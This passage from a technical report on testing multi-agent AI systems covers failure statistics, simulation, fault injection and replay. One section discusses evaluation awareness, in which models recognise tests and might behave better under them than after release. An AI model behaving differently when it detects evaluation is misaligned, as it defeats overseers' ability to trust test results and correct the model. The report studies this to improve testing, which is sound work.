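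The rule also assumes independent runs, but test cases are often variations on a few templates. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 runs count as only about 880 independent ones. The limit rises to roughly 1 in 290, or 170 failures a day. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it is certain that positive correlation raises the limit.

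The number of runs needed to test interactions grows faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 agents and 1,225 for 50. Testing each pair 3,000 times would take 30,000 runs for the small group and almost 3.7 million for the large one. These tests would still miss any failure that needs three agents, and 50 agents form 19,600 groups of three.

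These counts describe a worst case. Many agents never interact, and many others are copies. If the 50 agents come from five designs, there are only 15 pairs of designs to test, counting each design with itself. But copies can have different histories, and a test that treats them as interchangeable will miss failures that depend on those histories.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, that is as much evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. To confirm that the procedure catches 90% of unsafe systems, testers have to try it on a system with a known fault. Developers often build such systems, but according to Kaur they almost never report the catch rate. Deliberate searching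 is still the best way to test for rare failures, as long as somebody has thought of the failure to look for.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the harm it causes. An operator may accept 50 misfiled documents a day if staff can refile them, but not 50 wrong drug doses.

### Patterns that need weeks

Short tests can miss a pattern that is still growing. Suppose each round of spread in the k = 6 example takes a day. The expected number of new carriers is then about 2.5 on day 5 and 55 on day 22. A tester who stopped after a week would see a handful of errors and might attribute them to chance. In Emergence World, crime among the Gemini agents was still rising when the run ended on day 15.

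Memory also causes slow change. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that stores information between sessions becomes a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. Reid and colleagues add in their 2025 report that some behaviour appears only after agents have adapted to one another's strategies.

There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on testing agents by their main concern, with 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether a system stays valid over time. Some patterns plausibly take weeks to appear, and there is a clear mechanism for this, but nobody can yet say what share of serious failures a two-week test would miss.

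If a process depends more on the number of interactions than on the number of days, testers can speed it up by running the agents without pauses. The AI Village's search for an invented contact list, for example, took only hours of running time. But testers can't speed up processes that depend on outside events, such as a monthly billing cycle or customers slowly learning how to get a refund from an agent.

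### Unknown partners and later updates

An acceptance test uses the agents that exist on the day it is run. Richard and colleagues note that an agent may choose new tools or data sources while it runs, and that someone may add more agents after certification. The vendor may also replace the model. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent as a new agent if somebody rewords its prompt or gives it a new tool, because small changes can alter how the group behaves.

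In the letter-choosing experiments, the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention varied greatly from model to model. An operator who measured this tipping point and then changed the model would be relying on a number that no longer applied.

Freezing versions and repeating the test after every change partly solves the problem. This works well when one organisation controls all the agents and decides when to update them. It works less well when a vendor retires old versions, and it does not stop an agent's memory from growing. An operator also cannot freeze agents that belong to other organisations.

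Testers can still try their agent against a range of stand-ins for other agents, including slow, confused and hostile ones. This shows how it copes with the kinds of partners the testers thought of, but not what happens when thousands of strangers' agents respond to it and to one another, because no test included those agents.

### How release changes the environment

A system can be accurate on past data and become wrong because people act on its output. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it was supposed to predict.

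Suppose route A takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 extra cars, and route B always takes 30 minutes. A navigation agent forecasts 20 minutes for route A, which matches the traffic records. After release, 1,500 drivers follow the advice and route A takes 35 minutes. If the agent learns from this and forecasts 35, the drivers go back to route B, route A drops to 20 minutes, and the cycle starts again. A forecast of 30 minutes could stay right after drivers respond to it, because with 1,000 extra cars on route A, both routes take the same time and nobody gains by switching. Researchers call such a prediction performatively stable. A test on old traffic data would score the 20-minute forecast as correct and the stable one as an error.

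Richard and colleagues observe that deploying an agent also changes who decides what and who shares information with whom within the organisation. These changes affect how well people and machines work together, even though the technology is the same. When agents delegate to one another, the consequences of a failure also follow sooner.

An operator can reasonably ignore this effect if the system is small compared with its environment. If only 1% of those 1,500 drivers used the navigation agent, route A would take nine seconds longer. For the same reason, an operator can learn little about full release from a small pilot. A staged release, which puts the system into use for a growing share of cases, gives better evidence. Route A takes 21.5 minutes when 10% of the drivers use the agent and 23 minutes when 20% do, so an operator could extrapolate to 35 minutes at full use.

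Extrapolating in a straight line is risky near a tipping point. In the error-spread example, going from three readers to four doubles the average spread from 2.5 agents to 5. With a fifth reader, R reaches 1 and the average has no limit.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would pass and then behave worse after release.

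Strong evidence from 2026 indicates that many models can distinguish tests from real deployments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from both settings. A simple classifier trained on that activity could separate the two kinds of prompt in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The paper also reports, citing Anthropic, that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often written that it seemed to be in a test.

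In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure whether models can recognise an evaluation, and reported that frontier models often can. They also found problems in earlier measurements. A prompt that draws out this ability well in one model can do little better than chance in another, and the ranking of models can change depending on which model wrote the example conversations from real use. A claim that one model is more test-aware than another therefore needs care.

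A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. A classifier may pick up an internal difference that has no effect on what the model does, or one that reflects the odd wording of test prompts. Testers can make their cases more realistic by building them from real conversations, and can use Li and colleagues' benchmark to measure which tests are easiest to recognise. A clean result is still weaker evidence if the model might have recognised the test. Kaur makes this point about attack procedures, where a catch rate measured on a known faulty model will overstate the chance of catching faults in a model that behaves better under test than in deployment.

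Groups of agents might also recognise that they are being tested, though direct evidence of this is lacking. Tests often use scripted partners, fictional companies and invented customers, any of which might reveal the test. If all the agents run on the same model, they could all change their behaviour at once.

### Approving a system when nobody can list its actions

Someone has to decide whether to release a system even though nobody can list everything it might do. The US Department of War already faces this problem. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and it promised rigorous testing.

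According to Richard and colleagues, testing requires that engineers can divide or limit the possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent the rest. It has never required a complete list. A lift controller has many possible sequences of button presses, but they fall into a few types. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences of tool calls, before counting differences in what it writes. Each step also depends on the result of the one before, so a sequence that looks much like a tested one may end very differently. The requirements can be just as hard to define. Mirto and colleagues give the example of "escalate appropriately", which depends on context and on what has happened so far.

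Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices do not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims, provided the methods mature:

- The system works within stated limits on its tasks and conditions.
- The whole course of action was acceptable, as well as the final result.
- Software enforces certain constraints while the system runs.
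- Testers have measured how much the behaviour varies from one run to the next.

The insurer can't test a requirement as broad as "the agents handle claims safely", but it can test "no agent can pay out more than $5,000 without a human signature", because engineers can put that limit in the payment software and try to get round it. Companies treat new employees in much the same way. They don't list everything a claims handler might do, but they give the handler a spending limit and a supervisor.

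Richard and colleagues also want approval to expire under stated conditions, such as a new model or a new use. Renewing it would require fresh evidence. A named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### Testing the whole system for longer

One way to reduce these problems is to test the complete system for much longer. A longer test of the whole system can show interactions and slow patterns directly, and can reveal rarer failures. Such a test is enough when one organisation controls all the agents, can keep their versions fixed, and can tolerate failures at a rate that a test of practical length would reveal. An insurer with two agents that exchange fixed forms could meet these conditions, especially if staff can reverse a wrong payment.

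The number of clean runs needed rises steeply as the acceptable failure rate falls. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes three million clean runs, or 60 days at 50,000 cases a day. If the model changes on day 40, the earlier runs tested a different system. Long before language models, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing of life-critical software would take impractically long. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes three billion clean hours, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Running thousands of copies in parallel would help, but not enough, and it would not reproduce a pattern that takes months to develop in one system.

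Running a test for longer also doesn't add rival companies' agents or the public's response to the release. Even a pilot with real users can mislead. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, and their help can hide coordination problems that appear once they step back.

### Narrowing what agents may do

The other reply is to restrict what the agents can do until testers can cover all of it. This is enough when the harm requires a particular action and software outside the model can block it. If no agent has permission to delete a database, it doesn't matter how rarely one would try, or whether the model recognised the test. Testers then only have to check that the block works, and the block is ordinary software.

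They do have to check permissions in combination, as the example of the leaked medical record shows. Spera gives an efficient algorithm for this. It starts with the capabilities that a group of agents holds, adds everything that those capabilities unlock together, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the forbidden outcome is not in the final set, the agents can't reach it under the rules supplied. This guarantee depends on the quality of those rules, and the algorithm will miss any combination that nobody wrote down.

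Restrictions can also make other tests more reliable. An agent that starts every case with an empty memory does not drift from week to week. Reducing the number of readers from six to three lowers R from 1.2 to 0.6. If agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text, there are fewer kinds of message to test. Each restriction has a drawback. For example, an agent without memory will repeat questions, and one with fewer readers gets fewer corrections.

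Narrowing agents' permissions does not prevent harm that comes from permitted actions. Each honk in the Waymo parking lot followed the rules, and a pricing agent has to be able to set prices. A price cap would not stop two pricing agents from keeping their prices high, but it would limit how much customers paid.

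## Simulating the agent population

An agent-based simulation is a computer model that runs many interacting agents to see what the population does. An operator can use one to watch agents affect one another over many rounds, and can repeat the same situation hundreds of times, without involving real money or customers. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for multi-agent systems, but warn that its simplifications limit how well it predicts behaviour after release.

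Their report describes an imaginary manufacturer with four agents. One forecasts demand, and the others buy materials, schedule the factory and book transport. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units", and the other three act on the wrong figure. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions to materials it doesn't need. Most of the steps below use the same example.

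### Stating the question

A simulation needs a question specific enough to check against the results of each run. "Is the supply chain safe?" is too vague, but "How often does one misread figure lead to an order of more than twice real demand?" works because anyone can compare the orders in a run with the demand. With a specific question, the designers can also decide what to leave out of the simulation, such as the routes the trucks take.

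A simulation's outcome has to depend on what its agents do. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found a published result that did not meet this requirement. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which language models play households and decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its reported successes include a correlation of −0.92 between unemployment and output, similar to a pattern in real economies. Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin flips and got a correlation of −0.998. The software calculated output from the number of people working, so output had to fall when unemployment rose, however the decisions were made. Running a version with random decisions first is an easy way to catch this problem.

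### Choosing the agents

An operator can build the population from simple rules, from the real language-model agents, or from stand-ins, which are formulas that take little compute and are fitted to the real agents' decisions.

| Agents | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Very low | Only the behaviour that someone wrote down | The same random seed gives the same run |
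| Real language-model agents | A model call for every decision | The same agents as in live use, including their odd mistakes | Runs differ even from the same starting point |
| Fitted stand-ins | A small cost for fitting, then very low | Only what the fitting captured | The same random seed gives the same run |

An operator testing its own agents should normally use the real ones, with the model, prompts and tools they will have after release. The rest of the simulation can often follow simple rules. The manufacturer could run its four real agents against simulated suppliers that follow a rule, such as delivering late 5% of the time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes deciding which parts to simulate with language models and which with rules as a central design question, and cites work that favours mixing the two.

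Replacing language-model agents with a simpler model becomes attractive when the population is large. According to Itkin, one run with a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. Itkin instead collected 3,000 household decisions from a DeepSeek model for 44 cents, fitted a twelve-parameter formula to them, and used the formula to simulate the population on a laptop.

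A stand-in that copies single decisions well can still misrepresent how the population behaves. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) compared several stand-ins for agents that could change their stance on a topic. Some that were slightly less accurate on single decisions were much closer on the share of agents that changed stance. Operators should therefore check a stand-in against both individual agents and a smaller population of real agents.

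### Building the environment and the network

The environment includes everything the agents observe and change. For the manufacturer, that means customer demand, stock, delivery times and prices. Reid and colleagues also include the agents' messaging systems, shared databases and controls. If the real purchasing software blocks orders above a certain value, the simulated version has to block them too.

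Live data makes an environment more realistic but harder to repeat. Akkil and colleagues gave agents in Emergence World, their simulated town, access to real weather and news, which researchers can switch off. An operator comparing two designs should use recorded data, so that a storm during one run doesn't look like an effect of the design.

The network shows which agents affect which others, through messages, shared files or competition for the same stock. Its layout changes how far an error spreads and determines whether stand-ins will work. Itkin's simplest stand-ins treat the population as many copies of an average agent. If all the agents react to one shared signal, such as a published price, their random differences cancel out. The error in the population's average then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error.

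This fails when groups of agents receive different signals. If every purchasing agent in one region receives the same false report of a shortage, they err together, and adding agents to the region doesn't help. Itkin tested this with formulas fitted to 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In 12 of them, the error fell under a shared signal, stayed roughly level when each community had its own distorted signal, and fell again when the calculation treated communities separately. Agents that react only to their neighbours need an even more detailed model, because the number and arrangement of links matter.

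Averaging can also remove the behaviour an operator is looking for. Suppose one purchasing agent in 200 responds to a late delivery by ordering ten times what it needs, and this leads the other agents to over-order too. A stand-in fitted to the average response would order only slightly more than usual after each late delivery, so the wider over-ordering would never start in the simulation.

### Calibrating and checking the model

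Calibration means setting the numbers in a simulation to match data. The manufacturer could take delivery delays from its records. It could also measure how often the forecasting agent misreads charts by testing it on real reports with varied scales, colours and image quality, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

The next step is to check the simulation against patterns that played no part in the calibration. Itkin fitted stand-ins to individual household decisions, then measured the correlation between unemployment and wage inflation across the simulated economy. With a DeepSeek model that reasoned before answering, the correlation was −0.67, close to EconAgent's published −0.62. But related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with the same prompt. Without the reasoning step, the first model gave −0.43 or +0.04, depending on the wording. One close match among several attempts is weak evidence, and Itkin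 concludes that no set-up reproduced the published value reliably. EconAgent is also a simulation, so even a perfect match would show little about a real economy.

Different models can fit the same history. In Itkin's version of EconAgent, a correlation no stronger than about −0.43 could arise either because households work more when prices rise or because they change how much they spend, but only the first could produce −0.62. Measuring how spending varies with unemployment can separate the two explanations. Similarly, if the manufacturer had bought too much material in the past, misread charts and suppliers' minimum order sizes might explain the records equally well, but a better chart reader would fix only the misreading. Before relying on a simulation, an operator should look for a rival explanation that fits the data and a measurement that would distinguish the two.

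### Running enough random seeds

A random seed sets the chance events in a run, such as which delivery is late. One run shows only one of the possible outcomes, so the operator repeats the simulation with many seeds.

Suppose the supply chain collapses in 2% of runs. Setting 0.98ⁿ to 5%, as for rare failures in acceptance testing, gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a collapse at least once:

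n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The operator therefore needs 149 runs. With only 30, the chance of missing the collapse is 55%. If each run costs $30, 149 runs cost about $4,500, which is one reason to use stand-ins for some of the work.

Seeing a collapse once does not show how common collapses are. One collapse in 149 runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%. Twenty collapses in 1,000 runs narrow the range to about 1.2% to 3.1%. Adding runs does not correct a wrong assumption that they all share.

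### Varying the population

Some patterns appear only in populations above a certain size. In Itkin's simulated economy, the correlation between unemployment and inflation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500. Itkin also studied agents that read a list of the others' opinions and can adopt the majority view. A formula fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted that groups of up to roughly 900 would agree and larger ones would not, because the model got worse at spotting a slight majority in a long list. The limit disappeared when the prompt included a count of the opinions. The figure of 900 is uncertain, but operators should test populations larger than the one they plan to run, because a simulation with 100 agents would have shown agreement and missed this limit.

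The mix of agents also matters, so the manufacturer could replace one agent with another vendor's model, or give two agents different versions of the same model, as happens partway through an update.

Testers should also vary details that ought to make no difference. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. They wrote the same agent description in different formats, such as plain prose and a table. The format alone moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by one point.

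*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a wider check on small open models. Changes in presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in substance, such as a more selfish character, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. However, one presentation change, swapping the order of two options, cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 points. Operators can't tell in advance which details matter, so they should treat a result that holds for only one wording of the prompts as a lead to follow up.

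### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error at a chosen point and observing what follows. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), engineers first used it on processors and memory, and later on networks of software services. It suits failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

The manufacturer can inject the misread figure in at least three places:

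| Place | What the tester changes | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The chart-reading tool returns 105,000 when the chart shows 10,500 | Whether the forecasting agent compares the figure with earlier quarters |
| Hand-off | The forecast changes from 10,500 to 105,000 on its way to the purchasing agent | Whether the purchasing agent questions a tenfold jump |
| Memory | The shared record of last quarter's demand contains 105,000 | Whether the error comes back after someone has corrected the first forecast |

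The injected error should be the only difference between the faulty run and the clean one. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the software made the smallest edit that would introduce the error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares each faulty run with a clean run of the same task. If materials cost $20 a unit, the manufacturer spends $210,000 in the clean run and $2.1 million in the faulty one, so the misread figure adds $1.89 million before any overtime or transport. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so the tester needs many such pairs. Reid and colleagues also suggest timing how long a human manager takes to trace the strange orders back to the original figure.

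Agents can find a believable wrong number from a tool harder to handle than a crash. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected 12 types of fault into the tool responses of five agent set-ups, with ten tests of each type. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. Testers who inject only timeouts and network errors may therefore overestimate how well agents handle faults.

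The same fault can also lead to the same outcome for different reasons. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent may or may not see correct information after the fault. Suppose the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units in two runs. In one, it had already opened a sales report showing demand of about 10,000, so it ignored good evidence. In the other, it never had access to such a report, and the solution may be to give it one. Testers can tell these cases apart only with the trace, the stored record of what each agent saw and did. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault in the trace so that testers don't mistake it for a natural one.

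Fault injection measures how often an error spreads once it has occurred. To estimate the overall failure rate, the operator also needs to know how often the error occurs. If the forecasting agent misreads one chart in 500 and 60% of misreadings lead to a huge order, the rate is 0.6/500, or 0.12% of forecasts.

### Reporting the spread of outcomes

The average result of a set of simulation runs can be far from the result of every run. Suppose 98 of 100 runs waste $10,000 each and the other two collapse, wasting $5 million each. The average is $109,800, and a manager who saw only that figure might set aside $110,000 and be ruined by a collapse. The operator should report the typical result, the worst results, and the share of runs that ended in collapse.

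Requirements should also allow for variation. Mirto and colleagues observe that repeated runs of an agent can differ, so testers have to define how much variation is acceptable. The manufacturer might require that at most one run in 200 produces an order more than twice real demand.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for what the simulation leaves out. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 2% gives an estimated 6% in live use. They recommend larger factors for complex settings and smaller ones for well-tested simulations of simple settings, but give no formula, so choosing one is a matter of judgement.

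### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Simulations often use language models to play customers, suppliers or other people. Several recent studies have compared these simulated people with real people, and the simulated ones were usually too easy to deal with or too similar to one another.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test in which an agent helps airline and shop customers. It compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer across 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave too much information at once and rarely lost patience. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%.

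Operators can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated shop customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. Better prompts may not help much. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt meant to make simulated customers more realistic, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the customers' habits became more human, but their overall similarity to real people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

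Simulations can also start well and then drift away from human behaviour. Bin Tareaf ran twelve models through games with known human results, including one in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. People typically start by giving about half their money and give less as the rounds go on. Of the eleven models with complete results, eight matched people in the first round and none did in the tenth. Seven gave more at the end than at the start. Under a simple rule, where players give if others give, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, as they do with people. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones might do better, but the result shows that a language model isn't automatically more realistic than a rule.

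Simulated agents can match people's average behaviour and still be too similar to one another. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and kept the one whose average came closest to the human data, so we should expect some agreement on the average. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%. Individual agents varied less than people did, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random improved some of the measures, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

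Too little variety among the simulated agents can make a simulation exaggerate a failure or miss it. If all the simulated suppliers stop accepting orders at the same price, the supply chain may collapse suddenly, whereas real suppliers would have dropped out one by one. The simulation may also miss a panic that would start with one unusually nervous supplier if it includes no such supplier.

These four studies test language models as substitutes for people. The manufacturer's simulation can run the same agent software as the live system, so its weak point is the simulated suppliers and customers. None of the four studies compares a simulated fleet of AI agents with the same fleet after release, which is the evidence an operator would most want. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues recommend running a broad set of tests with language models and repeating a smaller set with people to check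 whether the main conclusions hold. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulated users and another to test them.

### Keeping the simulation current

A simulation becomes outdated when the live system changes, so every update to an agent has to go into the simulation too. Learned stand-ins take more work to update. *APS* (2026) notes that they generally need new training data when the underlying model, the prompt format or the population changes.

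The operator can also compare the simulation's predictions with what happens. Each month, the manufacturer could run the simulation with the latest demand and record the range that contains 90% of simulated orders. Real orders should fall outside that range about one month in ten. If they fall outside it much more often, the simulation needs recalibrating. The live failure rate can also replace the guess used to set the safety factor. If the simulation predicted failures in 1% of cases and the live system fails in 3%, the factor for similar predictions should be at least 3.

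Operators can use an up-to-date simulation to test a change before making it in the live system. Suppose the manufacturer wants the purchasing agent to ask a human about any order more than three times the previous quarter's. It can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same demand data. If the change cuts collapses from 2% of runs to 1%, the manufacturer needs about 2,300 runs of each version, by a standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fault injection can greatly reduce that number. If every run includes a misread figure, and the change cuts the share of runs that lead to a huge order from 60% to 30%, about 40 runs of each version are enough.

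The comparison holds only under the simulation's assumptions. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a system for simulating societies, says this of its own what-if experiments and adds that claims about real effects need outside evidence. In the manufacturer's simulation, a human might answer every query correctly within a minute. If real managers take a day, or approve the order without looking, the simulation will overstate the benefit until it is updated with measurements of what they do.

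## Replaying past cases and running in shadow

Replay means feeding recorded inputs to a system to see what it would have done. An insurer that wants to change its claims-assessment agent can run last month's claims through the new version and compare the decisions, without needing simulated customers. It can also re-run a claim that went badly wrong to look for the cause. Shadow running makes the same comparison on new claims as they arrive, and a staged release then lets the new agent make real decisions for a small share of them.

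### What to log

How well a replay works depends on what the trace contains. The table below draws on the fields that Chen, Wang and colleagues stored for 220 failed runs in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). It adds advice from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report and Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026).

| Part of the trace | What to store |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Prompts, tools, model and code versions, and the settings the software actually sent to the model |
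| Each step | Its place in the order, which copy of which agent acted, everything the agent saw and everything it produced |
| Tool calls | Name, arguments, returned values, errors and retries |
| Shared files and memory | Who created or changed each item, and on what evidence |
| Outcome | The final decision and what happened afterwards |

The evidence behind shared items is easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues point out that a label describing this evidence would have distinguished a real contact list from the empty file that misled agents in the AI Village.

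Khatchadourian's own logs show how a trace can go wrong. For Anthropic's models, they recorded a temperature of zero, the setting for the least random output, but the software never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default without marking it as one. It also erased the stored tool results for cases where the decision changed between runs, which are the cases an investigator would most want to examine.

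### Re-running a case

In a live re-run, the agents call the real tools again, so the result can differ because the agents changed or because the data did. In a controlled replay, software returns stored responses instead. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes one method, in which the software computes a hash (a short code) from the whole request to a model or tool. If a later request has the same hash, the software returns the stored response. Changing a single word of a prompt changes the hash, so a new version of an agent soon makes requests that have no stored response.

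A tester can also replay part of a case and run the rest live, which Chawla and Koul (2026) call cut-point replay in *Chronicle*. In the earlier example, the insurer's triage agent misread a claim for $1,200 as $12,000. The tester can replay that misreading from the record, run a new version of the assessment agent live, and see whether it questions the amount. The insurer can repeat this test after every code change. Chawla and Koul built such tests for six recorded failures. All six failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code and on harmless changes, though the model calls were simulated. Recording added 23 microseconds to each model or tool call, which is negligible compared with the time the call itself takes.

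Repeated runs differ even when nobody has changed anything, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that turning off this randomness doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable. The vendor processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can occasionally change a word and everything after it.

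Khatchadourian measured this variation in 2,957 runs of agents on made-up financial tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and called them in the same order in 26%. In one case, which involved a negative trade price, the agent quarantined the record every time but called the tool for alerting a human only once. Comparing final decisions would not have shown that difference. Comparing only tool calls would not show every difference in decisions either, because another model sometimes made the same calls in the same order and reached different decisions.

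The number of repeats affects these figures. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. An operator should therefore run the old and new versions the same number of times. It also helps to replay the old version against its own record. If the old agent now disagrees with its earlier decisions on 8% of claims, a new agent that disagrees on 10% has changed very little.

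### Where the record runs out

A replay stops being reliable once the new system does something the old one didn't. Suppose the old assessment agent asked a customer for a photo of the damage, received it and paid the claim. The new agent asks for a repair invoice. The trace contains no invoice, and nobody knows whether the customer would have sent one, complained or given up.

The tester has three options at that point, all with drawbacks. Returning the photo anyway gives the agent a reply that doesn't match its request. Stopping the replay leaves the rest of the case untested. Having a language model play the customer turns the replay into a simulation. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle requests with no stored response. The tester should also report how many cases reached that point, because the number grows quickly with each step. If the new agent departs from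 the record with probability 0.1 at each step, only about 35% of cases still match it after ten steps.

The same problem arises between agents, because recorded agents can't react to a new one. If the new assessment agent sends back more claims for clarification, a real triage agent might start filling in its forms differently. Replay is therefore good for testing the next decision in a known situation, but bad at showing patterns that depend on several agents adjusting to one another.

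### Reweighting old cases

Importance sampling estimates a new system's results from old records without inventing any responses. It gives more weight to cases in which the old system took an action that the new one would take more often. If the old agent offered a customer a settlement with probability 0.1 and the new one would do so with probability 0.2, each recorded offer counts twice. The method can work well for a single decision.

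Over a long sequence, the weights multiply. If a case has ten steps and the new system is twice as likely to take each recorded action, the weight is

2¹⁰ = 1,024

so one old case counts as much as 1,024 ordinary ones. Suppose the old agent chose evenly between two actions at every step, while the new agent always chooses the first. Only about one recorded case in 1,024 consists entirely of first choices, and every other case gets a weight of zero. Out of 10,000 records, about ten contribute to the estimate. If one of those ten happened to end in a large loss, the new system would appear to lose money in a tenth of its cases.

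This gets worse with several agents. Replacing three agents that each take ten such steps gives weights of 2³⁰, more than a billion. An operator can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it toward the old system's results. The calculation also requires the probability of each recorded action under both systems. This is hard to obtain for agents that write free text, because two differently worded messages may amount to the same action. Reweighting also cannot recover the result of an action the old system never took.

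### Finding the responsible agent and step

After a failure, replay can test a suspected cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Its test set, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive errors, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automatic accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

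Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces backward from the wrong answer through the steps that supplied its information, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which correction would have saved the run. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from the internal activity of a language model reading the trace. Chen and colleagues gave an agent the complete traces in their test set, TraceElephant, and let another version of the agent re-run the system to check its diagnosis.

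| Source | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When, all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, one hand-built system | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 67% | 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, one hand-built system | Not given | 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | Not given | 45% |
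| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | TraceElephant | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, with re-running | TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |

Random guessing finds the right step about 4% of the time in the hand-built system and 19% in the others, whose traces are shorter. The average over all of Who&When is about 14%, so Zhang and colleagues' best method was no better than chance at naming the step. The later methods clearly beat chance, but they still name the wrong step at least half the time. Chen and colleagues' figures also depend on the investigator knowing the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy falls to 26% with complete traces and 28% with re-running.

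Jin and colleagues report much higher step accuracy, 84% and 91%, on two other test sets. For each, they trained their method on failures from the same test set, much as an operator could train it on past failures of its own system. The failures in these two sets were also easier to diagnose. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model from July 2026 with no special training, found the right step in 54% and 64% of them when it read the traces step by step, compared with 19% and 32% on the two parts of Who&When.

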